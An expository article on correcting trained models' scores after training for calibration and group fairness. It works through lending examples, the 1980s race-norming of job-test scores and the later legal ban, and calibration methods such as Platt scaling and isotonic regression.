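# Correcting a trained model's predictions for calibration and group fairness

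## How a trained model's predictions can be corrected from outside

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without retraining the model. It applies to models that take what a bank, hospital, court or college knows about a person and return a score between 0 and 1, which the institution reads as the probability of some outcome, such as repaying a loan or finishing a course. These scores can be too high or too low on average, for everyone or only for some group. Even when they are right on average, they can lead to decisions whose errors fall unevenly, so that a bank refuses creditworthy people in one group more often than in another. Researchers study how far someone outside the model can correct either problem, and how little they need to change to do so.

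People who want to correct a model's predictions often have no access to the model's internals. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Fairness Theatre*, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges mostly buy dropout-prediction systems from vendors. The vendor selects the input features, defines the outcome, assembles the training data and fits the parameters, and the contract gives the college no access to any of this. The college keeps the scores, its students' group labels and its own records, and it chooses which scores put a student on an advisor's list. The researchers simulated these limits on a research system. Closed language models used as predictors give even less access. As Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) describe in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, they return output text and at best log probabilities, the logarithms of the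 probabilities the model gave to each candidate word or word fragment. GPT-4o's interface returned only the top 20.

Someone with access to the training pipeline has two other options. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting or resampling, and in-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a fairness term to what the model optimizes. Both have been studied more than post-processing. A 2024 survey, cited in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. But both require retraining, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that a vendor retrains on its own schedule.

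### What the corrector can see

Fitting a correction takes more information than applying one. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) specify what each step requires. Fitting requires the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, which in practice is estimated from labelled cases held out of the model's training. Applying the correction to a new person requires only that person's score and group, though the corrected decision may also depend on a coin flip. If the model returns a yes or no, and there are two groups and two outcomes, the joint distribution consists of eight probabilities, one for each combination of prediction, group and outcome.

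Other researchers make stronger or weaker assumptions about what information is available. Xian and colleagues separate the case where a person's group is known when the model is used from the harder case where it is not. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, distinguish "prediction-only access", which provides pairs of score and outcome, from "sample access", which adds each person's features.

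No test that uses only the score, group and outcome can distinguish certain scores that many people would judge differently, however much held-out data is available. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, while in the other it uses only a feature such as wealth, which predicts repayment and happens to correlate with the group. The joint distribution of score, group and outcome is identical in both scenarios.

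### The criteria

The outcome is $Y$ (1 if the person has it, 0 if not), the score is $S$, the group is $G$, the decision is $D$ (1 if positive), and $X$ is all the features the model receives, which may include $G$.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Base rate of group $g$ | $P(Y=1 \mid G=g)$ |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid S=p)=p$ for every score $p$ |
| Calibration within groups | $P(Y=1 \mid S=p,\,G=g)=p$ for every $p$ and $g$ |
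| True positive rate | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1,\,G=g)$ |
| False positive rate | $P(D=1 \mid Y=0,\,G=g)$ |
| Demographic parity | $P(D=1 \mid G=g)$ is equal for all $g$ |
| Equal opportunity | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1,\,G=g)$ is equal for all $g$ |
| Equalized odds | $P(D=1 \mid Y=y,\,G=g)$ is equal for all $g$, both for $y=1$ and for $y=0$ |
| Best possible predictor | $p^*(x)=P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ |
| Multiaccuracy | $E[Y-S \mid X\in C]=0$ for every group $C$ in a large collection |
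| Multicalibration | $E[Y-S \mid S=p,\,X\in C]=0$ for every $p$ and every such $C$ |

If a model is calibrated, one in ten patients with a score of 0.1 for heart disease has it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration within groups removes a decision-maker's incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The groups in the last two rows of the table may be numerous and may overlap (women, people over 60, women over 60 in a given district).

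Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are criteria for decisions. Demographic parity ignores the outcome, and Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also object that even a perfect predictor violates it if base rates differ between groups. Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Exact equality is rare in real data, so researchers usually report the largest gap between groups.

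### An example with two groups

For example, a lender might use a model to predict whether 100 people in group A and 100 in group B will repay a loan. The model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.8 | 50 people, 40 repay | 30 people, 24 repay |
| Scored 0.2 | 50 people, 10 repay | 70 people, 14 repay |
| Base rate | 50% | 38% |
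| Approved | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9.7% |

The scores are exactly calibrated in both groups, and the decisions are equally accurate, but the lender turns away 14 of the 38 people in B who would repay, compared with 10 of the 50 in A. All three decision criteria fail because approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, true positive rates by about 17 and false positive rates by about 10. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and equal error rates conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so the conflict does not depend on the particular numbers in this example.

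### How large a correction is, and what it costs

Let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new score and decision. The simplest measure of a correction's size is the share of decisions it changes, $P(D'\neq D)$. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, limit this share and look for the most accurate fair model within that limit. A limit of 0 keeps the old model, while a limit of 1 allows any change, so the problem becomes ordinary fair learning. They want small changes because organizations pay domain experts to validate a model before relying on it (they cite dam safety and precision medicine), and a large change can mean paying for validation again.

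Corrections that reach similar accuracy and fairness can change very different numbers of decisions, and post-processing does not always change few. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tuned several methods for demographic parity to similar accuracy and fairness on five datasets. On the Credit dataset, a post-processing rule that flips the model's least confident decisions changed 0.42% of decisions, while a method that retrains under a fairness constraint changed 18.41%. On the Dutch dataset, the same flipping rule changed 47.66%, more than any other method tested. The methods also largely affected different people. Of those whose decision was changed by at least one method, less than 9% had it changed by every method.

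Where the correction acts on scores, the usual measures are the mean absolute change, $E|S'-S|$, and the mean squared change, $E(S'-S)^2$. They disagree about concentration. Moving 20 people in a hundred by 0.6 and moving all hundred by 0.12 have the same mean absolute change, 0.12, but the mean squared change is 0.072 in the first case and 0.0144 in the second. A further option is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

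$$E\left[S'\ln\frac{S'}{S}+(1-S')\ln\frac{1-S'}{1-S}\right].$$

It heavily penalizes changes to near-certain scores. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, use it and related divergences to find the fair classifier nearest to a given one. The solution multiplies each old probability by a correction factor.

The loss in quality must be measured separately. Accuracy is $P(D=Y)$. Mean squared error, also called the Brier score, is $E(Y-S)^2$. Log loss is $-E[Y\ln S+(1-Y)\ln(1-S)]$. In the example, these are 80%, 0.16 and 0.50 in each group.

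### Why calibration repairs pay for themselves and parity repairs do not

Take all the people with score $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them who have the outcome. Their mean squared error is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which multiplies out to $p^2-2pq+q$. Adding and subtracting $q^2$, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does score by score, gives

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only the first part depends on the score, and it vanishes if the corrector replaces $p$ with $q$. Averaging over all scores, with $q(S)$ for the true rate among people scored $S$, yields the first identity:

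$$E(Y-S)^2-E(Y-q(S))^2=E(q(S)-S)^2.$$

Replacing each score with the true rate lowers mean squared error by exactly the mean squared change in the scores. Suppose the vendor in the example had reported 0.9 and 0.1 where the true rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Correcting every score by 0.1 would lower the error from 0.17 to 0.16, a reduction of $0.1^2$, without changing any decision. The same algebra holds for each group separately, so calibration within groups can be repaired by correcting each group's scores in this way.

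The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the split to Sanders in 1963. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for every proper loss, $q(S)$ does at least as well as any other relabelling of the scores. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For log loss, the gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new scores from the old.

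The corrector has to estimate $q$, and an estimate from $n$ held-out cases at a given score adds $q(1-q)/n$ to the expected error there. In the example where the model predicts 0.9 and the true rate is 0.8, estimating from 16 cases per score would cancel the whole gain on average, and 100 would keep 84% of it. Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B 0.38 is perfectly calibrated within groups but useless for choosing between applicants. Calibration this weak takes few labels to achieve. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) shows that forecasting the average of $N$ labels for everyone has an expected squared calibration error of at most $1/(4N)$, whereas the error in learning the true recalibration curve shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/3}$ in the worst case.

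What the flat scores throw away is the subject of the second identity. Start from the best possible predictor $p^*$ and let $h$ be any other score that someone computes from the same features, with or without coin flips. Write $Y-h$ as $(Y-p^*)+(p^*-h)$ and square it. Among people with the same features and the same coin flip, $p^*-h$ is fixed while $Y-p^*$ averages zero, so the cross term disappears:

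$$E(Y-h)^2-E(Y-p^*)^2=E(h-p^*)^2.$$

Any change to the best possible predictor raises mean squared error by exactly the mean squared change. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) derive this from Pythagoras' theorem in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* and use it to analyse how much demographic parity increases error. Recalibrating a score lowers the error by the mean squared change, because it moves predictions towards the truth rather than away from it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) derives both results from a single decomposition of the Brier score, conditioning on the score for recalibration and on all the features for changes to the best predictor.

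Suppose the scores in the example are the best possible, and the lender wants to approve 50% of B as well. A crude way is to pick 20 of B's 70 low scorers at random and raise their scores from 0.2 to 0.8. The mean squared change in B is $0.2\times0.6^2=0.072$, and the mean squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.232. Other methods add less error, but all of them add some. This method also doesn't satisfy the other fairness criteria, since B's false positive rate rises from 9.7% to about 35%, well above A's 20%.

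The increase in log loss is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the old score is now the first argument, because the true probability always comes first. Of the divergences that Alghamdi and colleagues allow, the one they label cross-entropy therefore measures exactly how much log loss increases when a perfect score is changed to satisfy parity.

Le Gouic and colleagues warn that their result does not carry over directly to accuracy. Reversing the better decision for someone whose true probability is $p$ lowers the expected number of correct decisions by $|2p-1|$. Each of the 20 reversals in the example lowers it by 0.6, so B's accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. If those 20 people had each had a true probability of 0.49, accuracy would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how close those people were to the threshold as well as on the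 share of decisions changed.

### When the starting score is poor

No real model is the best possible predictor. For an arbitrary starting score the second identity acquires an extra term:

$$E(Y-S')^2-E(Y-S)^2=E(S'-S)^2+2E[(S'-S)(S-p^*)].$$

The extra term is negative when the correction moves scores towards $p^*$. If $\delta$ is the root mean squared change in the score and $\varepsilon$ is the root mean squared distance of the old score from $p^*$, the term can range from $-2\delta\varepsilon$ to $2\delta\varepsilon$. A correction with $\delta < 2\varepsilon$ may therefore lower the error, but its size alone is not enough to tell whether it will.

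The effect of a parity repair on accuracy depends on what is wrong with the score. If the score is miscalibrated within a group, the repair may happen to improve its calibration, which the corrector can check on held-out data. A score can also be calibrated but coarse. Suppose the 14 people in B who repay despite a score of 0.2 all share a feature that the model receives but fails to use. Raising only their scores to 0.8 would cut B's mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.076 and lift its approval rate from 30% to 44%, improving both accuracy and parity. A corrector who has only scores and groups cannot identify these 14 people. Given only that information, a score calibrated within groups is already the best possible predictor, and the second identity applies in full. The corrector does lose accuracy by imposing parity, but that loss may badly overstate what someone able to build a better model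 would lose.

Hardt and colleagues bound this disadvantage for equalized odds. Their bound depends on $d$, the largest gap, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the actual score and the share under the best possible predictor. The best equalized-odds rule that a corrector can derive from the actual score has an expected loss at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above that of the best equalized-odds rule using all the features. With $d=0.05$ and a loss of 1 for each wrong decision, accuracy could still be about 14 percentage points lower, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless the starting score is already very close to the best possible.

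## Adjusting job-test scores by group in the 1980s, and what the law allows now

In 1981 the US Employment Service, a branch of the Department of Labor, kept its old General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) but gave state job offices a new scoring method that adjusted results by race. The test measured cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities, and the offices used it to decide which job seekers to refer to employers with vacancies. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* reports that Black test-takers averaged about one standard deviation below white test-takers, and Hispanic test-takers about half a standard deviation below. Referral by raw score would have excluded most Black applicants, and employers who relied on it would have risked lawsuits.

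### How the conversion worked

An office first combined a person's results into a raw score for each of five families of jobs. It then looked up that score in one of three tables, for Black, Hispanic and "other" applicants. Each table came from a norm group, a sample of people of that group who already held such jobs and had taken the test. If $F_g(s)$ is the share of norm group $g$ scoring at or below $s$, the reported score was the percentile

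$$s'=100\,F_g(s).$$

Gottfredson notes that in one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. If scores in two groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the conversion ranks people exactly as if the office had added the gap between the group averages to every score in the lower-scoring group. Every group then has the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds wherever an employer sets the cutoff.

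The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the system in its 1989 report *Fairness in Employment Testing*. The report's chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives an example with ten applicants, two openings and an employer who asks to see four people. When applicants were ranked against everyone, the top four were three white applicants at 71, 65 and 63 and a Black applicant at 60. The conversion raised the four Black applicants' scores from 60, 51, 48 and 38 to 82, 73, 70 and 60. The new top four were three Black applicants and the white applicant at 71, so two Black applicants replaced the white applicants at 65 and 63.

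Employers saw the converted score but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article in Reason magazine, says a handout told applicants that a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49 percent of test-takers nationwide. The Council's committee, which supported adjusting the scores, also called this way of reporting them deceptive.

The committee also criticized the norm groups, which were convenience samples of workers, although the offices used them to convert applicants' scores. Across 72 jobs, the median gap between minority and majority averages was 0.85 standard deviations, but it was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. A single national table would therefore overcorrect in some jobs and undercorrect in others. The committee wanted the Employment Service to measure the gap among applicants for the same job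 and then average the gaps across jobs.

### The Justice Department's challenge

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, wrote to the Employment Service that the practice was unlawful. According to *Issues in Equity and Law*, the legal chapter of the National Academies' report, he argued that recent Supreme Court decisions allowed government to use racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy persistent and egregious discrimination by a specific employer, whereas the job offices adjusted scores for every employer. He also cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, which expressly does not require preferential treatment to fix a racial imbalance. *Perspectives on within-group scoring* (Delahunty, 1988) gives the department's constitutional and statutory objections in full.

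Defenders of the conversion relied on Title VII's ban on disparate impact. The law forbids treating someone differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment), but since 1971 courts had also read it to forbid neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude one group, unless the employer can show that the practice is related to the job. Unadjusted GATB scores would have had a severe disparate impact. Appeals courts had approved some race-conscious scoring, and in one New York case allowed an extra 250 points for each minority candidate because the written exam underpredicted how well those candidates did the job. Other courts had struck down reweighted tests and separate lists by race. The two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until the Research Council had reported.

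### What the 1989 report found

The committee found the GATB a modest predictor of job performance, with scores that correlated at about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. It found no bias against Black workers in the usual technical sense, since a single prediction formula for everyone, if anything, slightly overpredicted their performance. But the errors still fell unevenly. The committee showed this with a study of 136 carpenters, splitting their test scores and job ratings into high and low.

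| | White carpenters (91) | Black carpenters (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 71 | 16 |
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 (85%) | 8 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Those passing who were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The second and third rows are the true and false positive rates, and on both the test favored white carpenters. On the last row it favored Black carpenters, because passing was weaker evidence that they would perform well on the job. The sample is small and the cutoffs were arbitrary, but the pattern follows when a test predicts weakly and the groups have different averages. The committee had recognized the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Kleinberg and colleagues later proved for risk scores.

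Some algebra shows how large an adjustment would give equally good workers in both groups the same average score. Suppose that test score and performance each have standard deviation 1 within each group and correlate at $r$, that the groups' average scores differ by $m$, and that a given score predicts the same performance in both. Average performance then differs by only $rm$. Put the majority's averages at zero and take workers whose performance is exactly $p$. Their average score is $rp$ in the majority and

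$$-m+r(p+rm)=rp-(1-r^2)m$$

in the minority. Equally good workers therefore score $(1-r^2)m$ apart. Adding that amount to each minority score gives what the committee called a performance-based score, a close relative of equalized odds for outcomes that come in degrees. With $r=0.3$ and $m=1$ the addition is 0.91, against 1 for the within-group conversion, so for the GATB the two were nearly the same. With a perfect test the addition would be zero.

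The committee then used the 72 studies that reported results by race to estimate how much within-group scoring would reduce the gain from selecting by test. An office that referred 20% of majority applicants would refer about 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 20% using within-group scores. The adjustment lowered the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The gain is proportional to that correlation, so it fell by about a tenth. Under a second set of assumptions, in which the test overpredicted minority performance, it fell by about a fifth. The committee considered such losses trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three, but much less so for an employer choosing one in ten or twenty.

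It recommended continuing the adjustments. It also asked the Employment Service to study a combined rule that refers everyone who qualifies under either ranking, which in the ten-person case means six people instead of four. Employers and applicants would see both a within-group percentile, labeled as such, and the person's chance of being an above-average worker. If test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers still has a 38% chance of being above average.

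Personnel psychologists mostly attacked the recommendation. Gottfredson objected that every unbiased but imperfect test fails the committee's standard when group averages differ, and that the errors burden low scorers of all races while the adjustment helps only some of them. She also reworked the carpenter data. Raising Black carpenters' scores by about one standard deviation would pass 14 of the 16 good workers instead of 8, but also 17 of the 29 poor ones instead of 5. More than half of the Black carpenters who passed would then be poor workers, and the share classified correctly would drop from 71% to 58%. The simulation covers only 45 people, and the loss is far larger than in the committee's estimates, but the algebra of the previous section predicts some loss from any change to a score that is already roughly calibrated. The committee had called its grounds for adjustment scientific,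 but only the error rates were a matter of evidence, and choosing which one to equalize was a judgment about fairness.

### The 1991 ban and *Ricci*

Two years later, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by group. According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, and once the public noticed, the sponsors of the 1991 bill accepted a ban to show that it was not a quota bill. Under the ban, subsection (l) of 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2, no one selecting or referring people for jobs or promotion may adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The text has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate, so the ban would now cover the 250-point adjustment in the New York case. The same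 act also wrote disparate impact into the statute, as subsection (k).

An employer whose test excludes one group can thus be sued either for leaving the scores alone or for correcting them. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, and the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a gap in pass rates is not enough. The majority reasoned that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it certainly cannot discard one to get a better racial distribution.

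New Haven also argued that it could have rounded scores to whole numbers and treated candidates with the same rounded score as equal, which would have made more minority candidates eligible. The Court answered that adopting this after seeing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would have violated subsection (l). Rounding applies the same rule to everyone, so a correction can be illegal in hiring even if it never uses an individual's race. This matters for the later methods that need no group label when used. The Court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. An employer can still measure error rates by group and build a better test for the next round.

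It is unclear how these rules apply to a hiring model. The statute's list of unlawful practices does not define an employment-related test, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's ranking of résumés is one. The Court also has not decided whether an employer is designing a test or altering its results when it fits a correction on past applicants and fixes it before new ones apply. In *Ricci*, the Court also left open whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and Justice Scalia, concurring, doubted that the disparate-impact provisions are consistent with that guarantee.

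### Unequal treatment, or the removal of an error

The objection to any group-specific correction is that two people with the same score get different results because of their race or sex. Reynolds argued this in 1986, and Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that government must treat citizens as individuals. The usual reply is that the same score may predict different performance in different groups. If Black workers who score 70 perform like white workers who score 75, an employer that treats a 70 the same for both groups undervalues the Black applicants, and adding five points to their scores corrects the error.

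That reply is sound for miscalibration and fits the New York exam, but it does not fit the GATB. The pooled formula slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance, so correcting calibration within groups would have lowered their scores. The committee wanted to correct the share of good workers whom the test rejected, and those rejections came from weak prediction. Adjusting scores by group moves such errors from some people to others, and only a better test reduces them overall. Subsection (l) does not distinguish between the two kinds of correction.

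### Outside employment

The ban covers only hiring and promotion. In criminal justice, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted something like the error-removal argument for sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it let judges consider a risk score that used the defendant's sex, because including sex made the score more accurate. The defendant had argued due process, so the court did not decide whether such a score violates equal protection. In health care, a 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act, 45 CFR 92.210, required providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but it did not prohibit every such use.

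Credit law is stricter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with limited exceptions, so setting a separate approval threshold for each group is legally risky. For decades the regulation also recognized disparate impact, which gave lenders a reason to look for models with smaller gaps. But Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact laws. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), they must also reassess pending cases and consent judgments that rest on the theory. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue under subsection (k).

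In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that it had not taken this position in nearly 50 years. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders openly favor a disadvantaged group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that for-profit lenders have practically lost that option, and reports a suit in federal court in Washington to vacate the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Disparate-impact claims are still available for home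 loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured lending. Lenders in those markets have one less federal reason to correct their scores, and the rule does not give them any new freedom to correct scores by group.

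In the EU, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the provider (developer) of a high-risk system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate, and must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The article does not settle whether a person's score may then depend on their group, which remains a matter for EU and national equality law. It also does not cover deployers, such as banks or colleges that use a vendor's model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to extend the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Parliament and the Council can change the proposal, so whether the Act will permit a deployer to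 collect the group labels that a correction needs depends on the text of the amended Act.

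## Calibration maps, from Platt scaling in 1999 to measuring the smallest repair

A calibration map is a function $\kappa$ that replaces every score $S$ with $\kappa(S)$, regardless of the person's group, so it needs no group labels. The ideal map is $q(S)$, the true rate at each score, which the corrector has to estimate from held-out data. The standard methods differ mainly in the shapes of map they allow. A rigid map needs few cases but may miss the true curve, while a flexible one can follow almost any curve but can also fit noise in the held-out data.

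### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Support vector machines, popular classifiers of the 1990s, output a signed distance from a boundary between two classes, which is not a probability. In 1999 Platt, in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, passed that output $z$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

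The corrector chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on held-out data. If the model gives scores between 0 and 1, $z$ is the logit, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ shifts them up or down. The overconfident vendor from the first section, who reported 0.9 and 0.1 where the true rates were 0.8 and 0.2, needs $a=0.63$ and $b=0$. Random forests, which average many decision trees, tend to be underconfident. According to *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the common software library scikit-learn, they rarely give scores near 0 or 1, so they need a slope above 1.

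Platt also softened the labels used to fit the curve. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative held-out cases, the target is $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ for positives and $1/(N_-+2)$ for negatives, instead of 1 and 0. *Probability Calibration Trees* derives these targets from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. With eight positive cases the upper target is 0.9, so a small sample cannot push scores all the way to 0 or 1.

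The S-curve fits well if scores within each outcome class follow a bell curve. *Beta calibration* shows that this assumption fails for many classifiers, including naive Bayes, which treats features as independent and so counts overlapping evidence twice. The paper adds a third parameter, which lets the map bend differently near 0 and near 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used a single parameter, the temperature $T$. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. No score crosses 0.5, so a lender that uses 0.5 as its cutoff makes the same decisions as before.

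### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning assumes no curve. The corrector sorts held-out cases by score, cuts them into $B$ bins and replaces each score with the share of people in its bin who have the outcome. Zadrozny and Elkan tried this in their 2001 paper *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, using ten equal-sized bins on a charity's mailing list, where about 5% of past donors gave again. A letter cost $0.68, so the charity should write to someone only if the probability of a gift times its likely size exceeds that. Decisions based on raw naive Bayes scores earned $9,531 on the test set, less than the $10,560 from writing to everybody. Binned scores earned $14,642. The raw scores had ranked donors well, but the charity needed probabilities it could multiply by dollars. Mean squared error fell only from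 0.10111 to 0.09528, which greatly understates the value of the repair.

Binning erases differences inside each bin, and by chance a higher bin can end up with a lower rate than its neighbor. Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, applied to classifier scores, prevents such reversals. It finds the non-decreasing map with the lowest squared error, and the data determine where the steps fall. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with each person's outcome and merges neighbors that are in the wrong order, as in this example with five people:

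| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The second and third people are out of order (1 comes before 0), so the algorithm gives both their average, 0.5. That is still above the fourth person's 0, so all three get their average, one third. The sequence no longer falls anywhere, so the algorithm stops. Five cases are far too few, as the ends of the table show. The score of exactly 0 is based on one person without the outcome, and if anyone who later receives that score has the outcome, log loss is infinite.

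### What each map needs

| Method | Parameters | Held-out data | Ranking of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Least | Preserved |
| Platt scaling | 2 | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases to come within $\varepsilon$ of its best curve | Preserved if $a>0$ |
| Histogram binning | $B$ | About $B/\varepsilon^2$ cases for an error of $\varepsilon$ | Ties within bins, occasional reversals between them |
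| Isotonic regression | One per step, with the number of steps set by the data | As a rule of thumb, 1,000 cases or more | Ties, but no reversals |

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) combines two of these methods. It fits Platt's curve, then bins the fitted values and gives everyone in a bin the average of those values. The fitted values vary much less within a bin than raw outcomes do, so the method needs only about $B+1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Binning also makes it possible to measure the remaining calibration error reliably, which a continuous map prevents because it gives almost everyone a different score.

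Simple maps often work better when data is scarce. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images to calibrate a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories. Before calibration, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling cut the gap to 1.3 points, histogram binning to 2.7 and isotonic regression to 5.0. Matrix scaling, a generalization of Platt's method with about 10,000 parameters here, widened it to 25.5. Results also depend on the model being calibrated. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after calibration, although other models had been better before it.

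More recent comparisons give less support for recalibrating by default. In *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark, no method consistently improved yes-or-no classifiers on tabular data, the kind banks and colleges hold. Binning made them worse on average, as did Platt scaling when $z$ was the probability instead of the logit. Platt scaling on probabilities probably did harm because no choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves the scores unchanged, so it distorts even a calibrated model. Recalibration clearly helped on 13 image tasks, where Platt scaling on logits did best. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the best methods were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which is another logistic map.

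### One map for everyone, or one per group

Suppose that in the two-group lending example, 35% of B's low scorers repay instead of 20%, while A's scores are still correct. Across both groups, 28.75% of the 120 people scored 0.2 now repay, so a map fitted to everyone moves all their scores to 0.2875. The scores are then perfectly calibrated overall, but they are almost 9 percentage points too high for A's low scorers, whose original scores were correct, and still about 6 points too low for B's. More data would not help, because a map that uses only the original score must give everyone with the same score the same new one.

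Fitting a separate map to each group leaves A's scores unchanged and moves B's 70 low scorers from 0.2 to 0.35, which lowers B's mean squared error by $0.7\times0.15^2=0.016$. Platt scaling fitted to B can make this change and keep the high scorers at 0.8 ($a=0.72$, $b=0.38$). Temperature scaling cannot, because any temperature that raises 0.2 also lowers 0.8. No decision changes at a cutoff of 0.5, but a lender with a cutoff of 0.3 would now approve all 70. The order stays the same within each group but changes across groups, since someone in B with an old score of 0.2 now ranks above someone in A with 0.3. A lender applying the map must know each applicant's group, and Regulation B makes using that information legally risky.

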